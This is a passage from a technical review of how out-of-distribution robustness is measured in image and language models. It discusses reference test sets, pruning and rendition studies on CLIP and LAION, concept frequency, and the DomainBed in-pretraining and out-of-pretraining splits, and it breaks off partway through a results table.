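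These could be real gains from better methods. The team draws no firm conclusion because the plane requires a reference for each training distribution, and it is unclear what that distribution is for these models. SLIP also trains on altered versions of the images, and averaging two sets of weights produces a model that was not itself trained on any data.

### What the method takes for granted

The reference test sets are not in-distribution for every model compared. The YFCC test set, for example, matches the training data of the YFCC models only. Shi and colleagues therefore assume that the training sets are all closer to one another than to the shifted test set. They argue that ImageNet, YFCC and LAION all consist of images collected in ordinary ways, whereas ImageNet-Sketch consists of sketches.

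This assumption is weakest for ImageNet-V2, the test on which the researchers demonstrated the reversal. Its makers repeated ImageNet's procedure, so it may well be closer to ImageNet than the YFCC test is. The assumption is also doubtful for LAION. If LAION contains many drawings, sketches are not far from the LAION models' training data. The researchers acknowledge that tests regarded as shifted may be less shifted for models trained on very large datasets, and that they did not study how differences between the references affect the result.

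Reference test sets are also hard to make, because each training set needs its own labelled test set and automatic labelling covered fewer than half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The labels also come from the same kind of text that the CLIP models learned from. If people often tag photographs of cars "jaguar", a model trained on those tags may agree with a wrong label that an ImageNet classifier would reject. This could raise the CLIP models' reference scores, and so lower their effective robustness, for reasons unrelated to recognising objects.

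In principle the formula extends to any number of references, but each one adds a weight to estimate, and good estimates require training more models. The study never used more than two training sets at a time. It also gives no value for OpenAI's original CLIP, whose results had prompted much of the interest in the subject, because the method requires knowing all the data each model was trained on.

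Adding a second reference can change the robustness ranking even among models trained on the same data. Shi and colleagues compared the rankings from one reference and from both using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For ImageNet models on ObjectNet, adding the LAION reference barely changed the ranking (τ = 0.97). For LAION models on ImageNet-V2, the ranking from the LAION reference alone tended to disagree with the ranking from both references (τ = −0.49). In such cases, they suggest looking at both results rather than replacing the single reference.

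### What a vanished gain means

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models do not have higher effective robustness than ordinary image classifiers. This is true as they define effective robustness, but the two kinds of model may still perform differently on shifted images.

Using the invented formula again, suppose model C scores 75% on both references and 64.5% on the shifted test. Model A scores 75% on x, 50% on y and 51.2% on the shifted test. Both models lie exactly on the plane, so both have an effective robustness of zero, which means only that C's advantage is what one would expect from its higher score on y. Someone who has shifted images to label should still choose C, because it is about 13 points more accurate on them.

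Whether the advantage counts as robustness depends on what the score on y measures. The LAION models may lose points on ImageNet only because they never learned its conventions, in which case the ImageNet reference understates how good they are. The gain measured from ImageNet alone would then be an artefact, and the second reference would correct it. Alternatively, the models may have learned from LAION to recognise objects in many styles, which would raise their accuracy on both the LAION reference and ImageNet-Sketch. That robustness would be real, but the plane would already account for it through the LAION reference score.

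A regression cannot distinguish these explanations. For ImageNet-V2, the artefact is the more natural explanation, since the images are much like ImageNet's and the original gain was under two points. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the second explanation is at least as plausible, because models with similar ImageNet scores differ greatly in how well they recognise renditions and sketches. The plane shows that accuracy on the LAION reference tracks this difference, but it does not show what causes the difference.

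Adding references until the gain disappears is also risky. If a researcher used the shifted test itself as a reference, every model would have an effective robustness of zero by construction. The reason for including a reference has to be that some of the models trained on its distribution, not that it improves the fit.

### Measuring something else on the same reference

A different remedy keeps ImageNet as the only reference and replaces accuracy with another measurement. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, a separate team with a different first author, measure how serious a model's mistakes are. Calling a cat a dog is a smaller mistake than calling it a car. The measure uses WordNet's hierarchy of concepts, in which any two classes have a lowest common ancestor (LCA), the most specific category that contains both. If the true class is y and the model predicts y′, the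 distance is

D(y′, y) = f(y) − f(LCA(y, y′)),

where f is a number that is higher for more specific categories. The model's score is the average distance over the images it gets wrong, so a lower score is better. The idea is that a model which recognises an ostrich by its long neck will mistake it for another bird, while a model that relies on the grass behind it may answer "lion".

The team tested 36 ordinary ImageNet models and 39 models that had learned from images with text. ImageNet accuracy explained 2% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R and 27% on ObjectNet. The severity of mistakes on ImageNet explained 78% on ImageNet-R and 92% on ObjectNet. For example, a CLIP model built on ResNet-50 is less accurate on ImageNet than an ordinary ResNet-50 (57.9% against 73.3%), but it makes milder mistakes there and is more accurate on ObjectNet (39.8% against 31.6%).

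This approach needs no knowledge of the training data and no second labelled test, and the team criticises the two-reference method for requiring several evaluation runs. But the approach fails on ImageNet-V2, where severity explained only 34% of the variation and accuracy explained 96%. The 75 models also fall into two clusters, so any measurement that differs between the two kinds of model would raise the correlation, even if it had little to do with robustness. The paper calls ID and OOD relative concepts and ImageNet a "reference anchor", which is close to Wortsman and colleagues' neutral naming. Even with ImageNet fixed as the anchor, which models look robust depends on what one measures on it.

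### The same reversal in language models

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, carried this kind of analysis over to language models, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They used loss instead of accuracy. Loss measures how improbable a model finds a piece of text, so lower is better. For models trained on the same data, the loss on one dataset predicts the loss on another:

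L_y ≈ K (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y,

where L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses such models could reach, and K and κ are constants found by fitting. The team changed one feature of training at a time and measured the area between the old curve and the new one. Changing the pretraining data gave an area of 0.22, compared with 0.02 for changing the architecture and 0.01 for changing the way the model splits text into units.

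They plot loss on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text, on the horizontal axis for all models, including those trained on other data. They call this choice arbitrary and report that their results held when they repeated the analysis with C4, another web collection. That is fair for their main question of what kind of change moves the curve, but the choice could still affect which pretraining data appears to give the better model.

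Two Mamba models with 421 million parameters were each trained on about 8 billion tokens, one from FineWeb-Edu and the other from C4. Their published losses were close on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely continuation of a short passage.

| Training data | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on C4 | Loss on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| C4 | 3.31 | 3.17 | 2.94 |

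With FineWeb-Edu as the reference, the C4 model looks better at transferring what it learned to HellaSwag, because it matches the FineWeb-Edu model there despite a much higher loss on the reference set. With C4 as the reference, the FineWeb-Edu model looks better for the same reason. As with ImageNet and YFCC, each model looks better when the reference is the dataset it did not train on.

### Does one shifted test predict another?

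The choice of shifted test also matters. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that most image datasets for studying shift cover only one kind of shift. Even a single test can combine images on which models behave in opposite ways.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the shifted images for a subset on which models with higher reference accuracy did worse. To guard against chance, they chose the subset using some of the models and tested it on others. In one experiment, the models had to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from a source absent from their training data. The correlation between reference and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 X-rays, but −0.60 on a subset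 of 55,000. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The effect varied by dataset, and in a set of sketches they found it in only about 6% of the images.

Effective robustness depends on the overall trend, so a model can score zero and still do worse than weaker models on most of the test. When Salaudeen and colleagues tried zero-shot vision-language models on the selected images, the correlations were positive again, between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness. These models were not explicitly trained on either the reference or the shifted images, so both sets may be OOD for them, or both may have been in their training data, since many of the datasets are public.

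Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that if a shift penalises models for relying on unreliable shortcuts, higher reference accuracy should stop predicting higher shifted accuracy. A tight linear trend between the two accuracies would then be a sign that the test does not penalise shortcuts. This is a problem for effective robustness, which can only be computed reliably where the trend is tight.

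Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked whether a language model that does unexpectedly well on one shifted test also does so on others. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For fine-tuning, they used 32, 64 or 128 examples from either SNLI, whose sentences are based on image captions, or MNLI, which covers many kinds of writing and speech. The fine-tuning dataset served as the reference, and seven other datasets were the shifted tests. Some came from ordinary sources such as science exams, and others from deliberate attempts to mislead models.

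Because better models tend to do better on every test, the team first removed the part of each score that the reference score predicts. At each checkpoint t during fine-tuning, they computed

e_t = s_t − f(r_t),

where s_t is the score on a shifted test, r_t the score on the reference, and f a curve fitted to the checkpoints. This is effective robustness with checkpoints of one model in place of many different models. They then correlated the values of e for each pair of shifted tests.

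The correlations between tests followed no general pattern. Two tests could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations did not become stronger in larger models or differ much between the two fine-tuning datasets. The models' ranking on ordinary scores also depended on the test. After fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples, the largest OPT model scored 96.1% on SNLI and the largest OLMo 2 model scored 98.0%. OPT did better on SciTail, which is drawn from science exams, by 76.8% to 60.7%. On PAWS, which uses misleading paraphrases and where guessing would give 50%, OLMo 2 scored 69.6% and OPT 49.7%.

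Boglioni and colleagues conclude that claims about generalisation need several shifted tests. Their evidence is stronger for some models than for others. The OPT models were close to guessing on three of the seven tests, and scores at that level vary mostly by chance, so correlations there would probably be erratic even if robustness did carry over from one test to another. This explanation is less convincing for the largest OLMo 2 model, which scored above 60% on all seven after training on SNLI. The study covers a single task, and the team could not establish whether any of the tests were in the models' pretraining data, because most of their checks were inconclusive.

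## Does CLIP do well on shifted tests because its training data resembles them?

CLIP models recognise sketches and other renditions much better than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy. A regression on reference scores cannot explain why, but researchers can test the effect of the training data by changing it and retraining CLIP. Removing the training images that most closely resemble the test images lowers CLIP's accuracy by only a few points, while removing almost all sketches, paintings and other renditions cuts its accuracy on such images by about half.

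### Ruling out other explanations

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of training images, the captions used in training, the written prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss used as the training objective. They ruled out the number of images because Taori, Miller and their colleagues had already found that it does not change effective robustness.

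To test the role of captions, the team needed models trained on the same images with and without text. ImageNet has labels but no captions, so they traced its photographs to Flickr and recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that users had written. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, covers 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images. The team trained a CLIP model on these images and their captions, and a classifier with the same image encoder on the same images and their labels. On most shifted tests, the two kinds of model followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, which had been trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

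The team then removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset on which CLIP does become more robust than ImageNet models. They first trained an image encoder on the photographs alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained with all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

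Prompts and the contrastive loss did not explain the robustness either. More than a hundred experiments used different prompts, some of which put random words around the class name. Effective robustness sometimes rose, but only as much as it would from mixing the model's answers with random guesses. Models trained on ImageNet with other contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP does well on shifted tests mainly because of its training images, and they credit the greater diversity of those images. Their experiments support the claim about training images better than the claim about diversity, because YFCC and ImageNet differ in other ways too. They also used ImageNet as the only reference, and most of the YFCC models' advantage disappeared when Shi and colleagues added a second one. YFCC and LAION may help because they are varied, or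 because they contain images like those in the tests.

### Measuring how close a test image is to the training data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, set out to test whether CLIP succeeds because of close matches in its training data. They used an existing CLIP model to turn every image into an embedding and compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The nearest-neighbour similarity of a test image t_i to a training set D is its similarity to the closest image x in that set:

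s_i(D) = max_{x ∈ D} s(t_i, x).

Images that lie close together in this space tend to share both content and style, so the nearest neighbour of a sketched dog is likely to be another sketched dog if the training set has one. The measure depends on the model that produces the embeddings. When the team repeated part of the analysis with a much larger CLIP model, the new similarities correlated with the original ones at 0.80 to 0.93 on six tests.

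The training set was LAION-400M. The table shows how many images in each test have a near-duplicate in ImageNet's training set or in LAION-400M, and how many have their nearest neighbour in LAION-400M rather than in ImageNet.

| Test | Near-duplicate in ImageNet | Near-duplicate in LAION-400M | Nearest neighbour in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 2.67% | 0.14% | 16.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.10% | 0.24% | 39.0% |
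| ImageNet-A | 0.13% | 0.07% | 47.4% |
| ObjectNet | 0% | 0% | 63.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35% | 0.99% | 87.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.04% | 3.1% | 97.9% |

Most of the nearest neighbours of ImageNet's validation images and of ImageNet-V2 images come from ImageNet's training set, even though LAION-400M is about 300 times as large. For sketches and renditions, the nearest neighbours come overwhelmingly from LAION-400M. ImageNet-Sketch is therefore far from ImageNet, as its makers intended, and much closer to LAION.

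Nearest-neighbour similarity also predicts which images CLIP gets right. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly labelled 35% of the sketches that had no close match in the training data (a similarity of about 0.38) and up to 69% of those with near-duplicates. The close matches may not have caused the higher accuracy, because a clear, conventional drawing of a lemon, for example, may both have more lookalikes on the web and be easier to recognise.

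To find out, the team trained new models on reduced versions of LAION-200M, which is LAION-400M without its many duplicates and gives almost the same accuracy. They removed 50, 100 or 150 million images, choosing those most similar to a test, those least similar to it, or a random selection. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and on ImageNet's validation images fell much faster when they removed the most similar images first. Removing the 100 million least similar images did not lower accuracy.

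The team tested whether the most similar images were just the best ones for training in general, using MNIST and SVHN, two sets of digit images that look nothing like ImageNet. In several cases, removing the images closest to ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet raised accuracy on the digits, so those images helped on particular tests rather than on all of them.

### Removing only the closest images

A cut of 50 million images takes out far more than close matches. For their main experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed only the images that made LAION closer to a test than ImageNet is. They define the "similarity gap" between a training set D and a test set T as the collection of all the nearest-neighbour similarities:

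S(D, T) = { s_i(D) : t_i ∈ T }.

Despite its name, the similarity gap is a list with one similarity for each test image, and high values mean that the training set is close to the test. To give LAION the same list as ImageNet, the team went through the test images one by one and deleted every LAION image x for which

s(t_i, x) > s_i(ImageNet).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ImageNet training image most similar to a test sketch of a lemon has a similarity of 0.6 to it. The team would then remove a LAION image with a similarity of 0.8 to that sketch, but keep one with a similarity of 0.5 unless it was too similar to another test image. They also added ImageNet's training images to LAION, so that the closest remaining image to each test image was exactly as similar as the closest one in ImageNet. They then trained a CLIP model from scratch on each version of the data. The table gives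 accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M plus ImageNet | None | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| Pruned against all six tests | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

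Pruning against ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 points, about a tenth of the original score. The pruned model still labelled 44.8% of the sketches correctly, compared with the roughly 14% expected from the line that fits ImageNet models, given its 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet. It did so even though no image in its training data was closer to any sketch than that sketch's closest ImageNet image. Pruning against each of the four tests made of ordinary photographs removed fewer than 400,000 images and barely changed accuracy.

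The experiment shows that the closest matches account for only a small part of CLIP's advantage on sketches, but not that CLIP can recognise sketches without training on any. Pruning makes the closest image equally close in both datasets, but LAION still had 8.9 million images just below the limit for ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. The team acknowledged that sketches of other animals and objects remained, and did not claim to have measured performance on a completely unfamiliar style. That would have required finding every sketch in LAION and deciding whether a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug counts as one.

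### Removing a whole style

Several members of the team then built a classifier to find such images (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They call it sample contamination when the training data contains copies of test images, and domain contamination when it contains other images in the same style.

One researcher labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M by hand, along with 1,000 from each of twelve test sets. An image was "natural" if it preserved fine texture, as photographs do, and a "rendition" if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. Mixed cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, were "ambiguous". Two colleagues relabelled 3,000 of the LAION images, and the majority vote matched the original label 93% of the time.

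The team used 13,000 of the labelled images to train one classifier that picks out natural images and another that picks out renditions. They set both strictly enough that 98% of the images each one accepted in a validation set were of the right type. As a result, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions in that set. The team then used the classifiers to extract two single-style datasets from LAION-200M, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million, and left the remaining images out of both.

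The classifiers also showed that the earlier pruning had left most of the renditions in place. In the version of LAION pruned against all six tests, at least 6.4% of the images, or more than 11 million, were renditions. The share was 7.9% in LAION-200M before pruning and 0.4% in ImageNet's training set.

The team then trained CLIP on LAION-Natural, on a random sample of LAION-200M of the same size, and on a version of LAION-Natural in which renditions replaced 13 million natural images. They tested these models on ImageNet, its variants and DomainNet, a collection of 345 kinds of object in six styles: photographs, paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick doodles. Some of the test sets mixed natural images with renditions. In a sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, for instance, 22 were natural and 119 ambiguous. So the team also made "clean" versions that keep only images their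 classifiers confidently assigned to the intended style. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data (57 million images) | Natural tests | Rendition tests | Clean natural tests | Clean rendition tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |

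The model trained only on natural images did about as well as the others on photographs, but on most of the clean rendition tests its accuracy was around 0.4 times that of a model trained on a random sample. This ratio hardly changed across training sets of 4 to 57 million images. The model's effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch was also much closer to that of ImageNet models.

The paper concludes that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". This somewhat overstates the results. Guessing would give less than 1% accuracy on these tests, so an accuracy of 17.8% shows that photographs do teach CLIP something about drawings. In another experiment, models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions in their training data to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

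LAION-Natural differs from a random sample in more than style. It lacks the ambiguous images, and the objects it shows were not controlled. The missing ambiguous images cannot be the main reason for the low score, because adding only clear renditions fully restored accuracy. Their absence may still matter, since the random sample reached the same accuracy with an estimated 4.5 to 8 million renditions instead of 13 million. The choice of objects is harder to rule out, because the added renditions may have helped either by teaching CLIP what drawings look like in general or by showing it drawings of the objects in the tests.

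Training CLIP repeatedly from scratch takes a lot of compute. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, instead further trained a finished CLIP model to make it unable to tell DomainNet images from random noise. Its accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on DomainNet's sketches and from 12.1% to 0.3% on its doodles. But it also fell from 80.5% to 73.3% on DomainNet's photographs and from 54.2% to 48.8% on ImageNet, so the model had lost more than its knowledge of particular styles.

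### Similar items and covered styles

The two LAION studies have compatible results, although they appear to disagree about whether resemblance between training and test data matters, and *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* presents its result as a direct challenge to the earlier one. The experiments changed different relations between the training data and the test. One is item similarity, which is how closely a test image resembles its nearest training image, and the other is domain coverage, which concerns all the training images that share the style of the whole test.

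A training set can cover a test's style without containing close matches to its images, and vice versa. For a test of 100 sketches, a training set with a near-copy of each and no other sketches would contain a close match for every test image but almost none of the style. If the training set instead had a million sketches, none of them close to any of the 100, it would cover the style well without any close matches. Pruning moved LAION towards this second case by removing the closest matches to each test image while leaving millions of other drawings, from which CLIP could learn how lines on paper represent objects.

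LAION-Natural has both low coverage and low item similarity, because a dataset without sketches also has no near-copies of sketches. CLIP's poor results after training on it therefore cannot show on their own that coverage matters more than item similarity. The evidence comes from comparing the two studies. CLIP lost about a tenth of its accuracy on sketches when trained without the closest matches, and about half its accuracy on renditions when trained with almost no images in that style. The comparison is rough because the studies used training sets of different sizes and averaged over different tests, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the benefit comes from the less similar renditions.

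An image can be out-of-distribution (OOD) for CLIP even when its style is not. A sketch of a lemon may be unlike anything in LAION even though LAION contains millions of renditions. A near-duplicate search would find no match for the sketch, but a count of renditions would show that its style is common. Writers who call a test OOD based on either check should state which one they used.

### Sketches of some objects but not others

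If drawings of cats help CLIP recognise drawings of dogs, it must be combining the drawing style it learned from cats with what it learned about dogs from photographs. Researchers call this compositional generalisation. LAION is too large and messy to test this directly. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) therefore built smaller training sets with controlled styles and objects.

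Every training set included ImageNet-Captions and DomainNet's photographs, so every model was trained on photographs of all the kinds of object in the test. Each test used the same 15 kinds, including bananas, lions and tractors, in one of DomainNet's other styles. The models chose among all 345 DomainNet class names. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the styles.

| Training images in addition to photographs | Clip art | Sketches | Doodles |
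|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 19.5 | 0.8 |
| The four other styles, all objects | 27.4 | 30.1 | 4.8 |
| The test style, without the 15 test objects | 17.1 | 19.2 | 2.0 |
| The four other styles, and the test style without the 15 test objects | 27.6 | 28.1 | 1.7 |
| All five styles, all objects | 36.6 | 44.3 | 51.5 |

Training on clip art, paintings, infographics and doodles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, even though the training data included no sketches from DomainNet. Clip art and paintings helped most. Related styles can therefore partly make up for a style that is missing from the training data. This may be one reason CLIP did so badly after training on LAION-Natural, which excluded all these styles at once.

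Adding sketches of the other 330 objects lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned a shortcut. Every sketch in training showed one of the 330 objects, and all 330 were among the possible answers, so a model could learn to answer every sketch with one of those names. To test this, the team replaced the sketches with ImageNet-Sketch images of objects that were not among the answers. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% without the other styles and from 28.1% to 36.9% with them. The best of these models was trained on no sketches of the test objects, but its accuracy was 70% of the way from that of the photographs-only model to that of the model trained on everything.

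The team suggests that the same ability explains why pruning LAION hurt performance so little, since sketches of other objects and images in many other styles remained. They say this hypothesis needs further tests. Pruning did not sort images by object, so LAION may also have kept sketches of the same objects that were less similar to the test images, which would make the task easier than the one in their experiment.

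A model trained on images in a style may still fail to recognise new objects in that style. One model was trained on all the styles, but without doodles of the 15 test objects. It labelled 50.7% of doodles correctly when its training data included doodles of the same kind of object, and 1.7% when it did not. Measurements of activity inside the network showed that it processed doodles differently from other images of the same objects, which may be why training on those other images did not carry over to doodles.

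These experiments separate style from object more cleanly than the LAION studies, but at a much smaller scale. The training sets had between about 0.5 and 10 million images, and the results are based on 15 objects. Control over style also weakened as the data grew. When the team replaced ImageNet-Captions with CC12M, a web collection of about 12 million image-text pairs, the "natural-only" model already scored 48.3% on sketches, and adding the four other styles raised this only to 51.2%. The team's explanation is that CC12M already contains many sketches and clip-art images.

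The experiments also complicate what Fang and colleagues found about captions. Ordinary classifiers became more robust as the team added styles to the training data, but CLIP models trained on the same mixtures were consistently better. Captions may therefore contribute to robustness, even if the choice of images matters more.

### How often the training data shows an object

CLIP's accuracy also depends on how often each object occurs in its training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 tests appeared in five pretraining datasets. An image-text pair counted only if the concept appeared in the caption and an image-tagging program found it in the picture. Checking both matters because captions often do not match their images. In YFCC-15M, the caption and picture had no concept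 in common in 36% of pairs.

Across ten CLIP models, accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency f:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ f,

where a and b are constants for a given model and set of tests. If b were 10 points, for example, a concept with 1,000 training images and 40% accuracy would need 10,000 images to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%. The team found a similar pattern in 24 models that generate images from text.

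Training data is also more likely to contain close matches to test images of common concepts, so this similarity might explain why accuracy rises with concept frequency. Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images in LAION-200M that were most similar to the tests and trained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but it still increased with concept frequency in the same way. The trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial images with a deliberately different mix of concepts.

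The team then built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on its 130,000 images than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for stronger models. The images are ordinary web pictures, so the test is hard because of their subjects rather than their style.

Frequency may not be the whole cause. The study did not vary how often a given concept appeared in the training data, and rare concepts may be harder for other reasons, such as a tropical kingbird being easy to confuse with other birds. Object frequency also cannot explain why CLIP does worse on sketches than on photographs. ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch have the same 1,000 classes, so the count for "lemon" is the same for both tests.

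An image can also be new because it combines familiar objects in an unfamiliar way. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, used the same counting method to find test images whose objects all occurred in the pretraining data, but never all together. The task was to find the right image for a caption, or the right caption for an image. To predict success, they took the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies:

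f_avg = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_n)^(1/n).

If an image contains one object that occurs a million times and another that occurs 100 times, the geometric mean is 10,000, far below the ordinary average of about 500,000. A rare object therefore lowers the prediction sharply. The geometric mean predicted CLIP's success on new combinations as well as on familiar ones. When searching for images by caption, CLIP did about equally well on both.

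Some of these combinations may not have been entirely new to the models, because the count missed objects that appeared in a training image but not in its caption. The study also covers only objects, and its result may not extend to styles. Kempf and colleagues' models had learned the test objects from photographs and had been trained on thousands of doodles, but could not recognise doodles of those objects.

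## Can image tests be chosen or built to lie outside the pretraining data?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed drawings from LAION and retrained CLIP, which made ImageNet-Sketch and similar tests unfamiliar again. Nobody can do this to a finished model, so other researchers have changed the test instead. One team sorted the images in existing tests by how well CLIP had learned to match them with their labels. Another distorted photographs in ways it considered too strange to be common on the web. Models do much worse on both kinds of test, but neither team could show directly that the pretraining data lacked such images.

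### Sorting images by what CLIP has learned

The sorting comes from research on domain generalisation, in which a model trains on several kinds of image, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then has to classify images of a kind left out of that training, such as sketches. The usual tests are five datasets from the DomainBed collection. PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet contain images in several styles, VLCS combines photographs from four older datasets, and TerraIncognita contains pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at four locations.

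Researchers in domain generalization now usually start from CLIP, which may already have learned from the kind of image they hold out for testing. Yu (2024) warned in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that pretrained weights can leak information about the test. Training from scratch would be safest, but most common datasets are too small for it, so Yu suggested a compromise of starting with weights from self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) kept CLIP in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* and divided the test images instead.

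They give each image an alignment score, which is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the embedding of a caption with the correct label:

A(I, T) = ⟨f_I(I), f_T(T)⟩ / (‖f_I(I)‖ · ‖f_T(T)‖),

where I is the image, T is a caption such as "a photo of a dog", and f_I and f_T are CLIP's image and text encoders before any fine-tuning. The team used an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M. Most images in DomainBed score between 0.15 and 0.4.

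To choose a threshold, the team fine-tuned the model with a recent domain generalisation method, grouped the test images by their original alignment scores and plotted the fine-tuned model's accuracy for each group. Accuracy was almost zero for the lowest scores and nearly perfect for the highest. The team set the threshold at 0.21, where accuracy begins to rise steeply. They call images above it "in-pretraining" (IP) and images below it "out-of-pretraining" (OOP), and they named the resulting test sets DomainBed-IP and DomainBed-OOP. They acknowledge that the threshold is somewhat subjective, and they published the scores so that others can choose a different one.

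They also discarded images at both extremes. Images above 0.4 often contained the object's name in writing, which CLIP can read. Images below 0.15 often had the wrong label, which the team found by checking 100 images from each range of scores. The lower cutoff removed 12.4% of VLCS, although even in the worst range only a third of the VLCS labels were wrong. Many of the discarded images were therefore correctly labelled pictures that CLIP had learned especially badly. Some wrong labels also remain in the OOP half. Between 0.15 and 0.20, the team found errors in 11% of the DomainNet sample and 23% of the TerraIncognita sample, and a model that names the object correctly in such an image is marked wrong.

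### An image can be in the training data and still be "out-of-pretraining"

The alignment score measures only what the model learned, although the two names suggest that Teterwak and colleagues checked which images were in LAION. They say that they make no assumption about how or why an image came to be well aligned. When they did search LAION for the nearest neighbours of the test images, they found exact duplicates. A duplicate does not guarantee a high score, because its caption in LAION may have had little to do with the test label.

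The OOP halves of PACS and VLCS consist largely of images labelled "person", though the web has many pictures of people. One likely reason is that web captions tend to give someone's name or job, or describe what they are doing, so CLIP has had little training in matching such pictures with "a photo of a person". Conversely, a drawing unlike any in the training data may score highly, and so count as IP, because the model has learned to recognise the object in other styles.

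The score also depends on both the image and its label. A photograph of a dog on a sofa might be IP in a test where the right answer is "dog" and OOP in one where it is "sofa", even though the label doesn't affect whether the photograph is in the training data. The team found that images in which the labelled object is small tend to have lower scores, except in TerraIncognita. In one part of VLCS, for instance, the OOP pictures of cars often show historic buildings with a car somewhere in the scene. These photographs are ordinary, and their low scores come from a mismatch between what they mostly show and the label.

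Nearest-neighbour similarity, which compares a test image with the closest training image, measures more directly what the data contained. The team also split DomainBed by this measure, and accuracy differed much less between the two halves. On PACS, accuracy was 97.2% for the images most similar to LAION and 95.6% for the rest, and on VLCS the less similar images had the higher accuracy. TerraIncognita was an exception, with 60.6% for the more similar images and 42.9% for the rest. The team concludes that how well a model learned its data matters more than whether the data contained similar images. However, the comparison is uneven because only the alignment score uses the correct label.

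### Accuracy on the two halves of DomainBed

Teterwak and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with a range of methods, each time leaving out one domain for testing. For comparison, they also trained a model they call the oracle on 80% of the images from every domain, including the test domain, and tested it on the remaining 20%. Its accuracy shows roughly how well the same network can do when it has been trained on the test domain. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of the oracle and CLIPood, one of the strongest methods, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models and uses CLIP's text encoder during training.

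| Dataset | CLIPood, IP | Oracle, IP | CLIPood, OOP | Oracle, OOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 78.9 | 81.6 | 33.9 | 48.8 |
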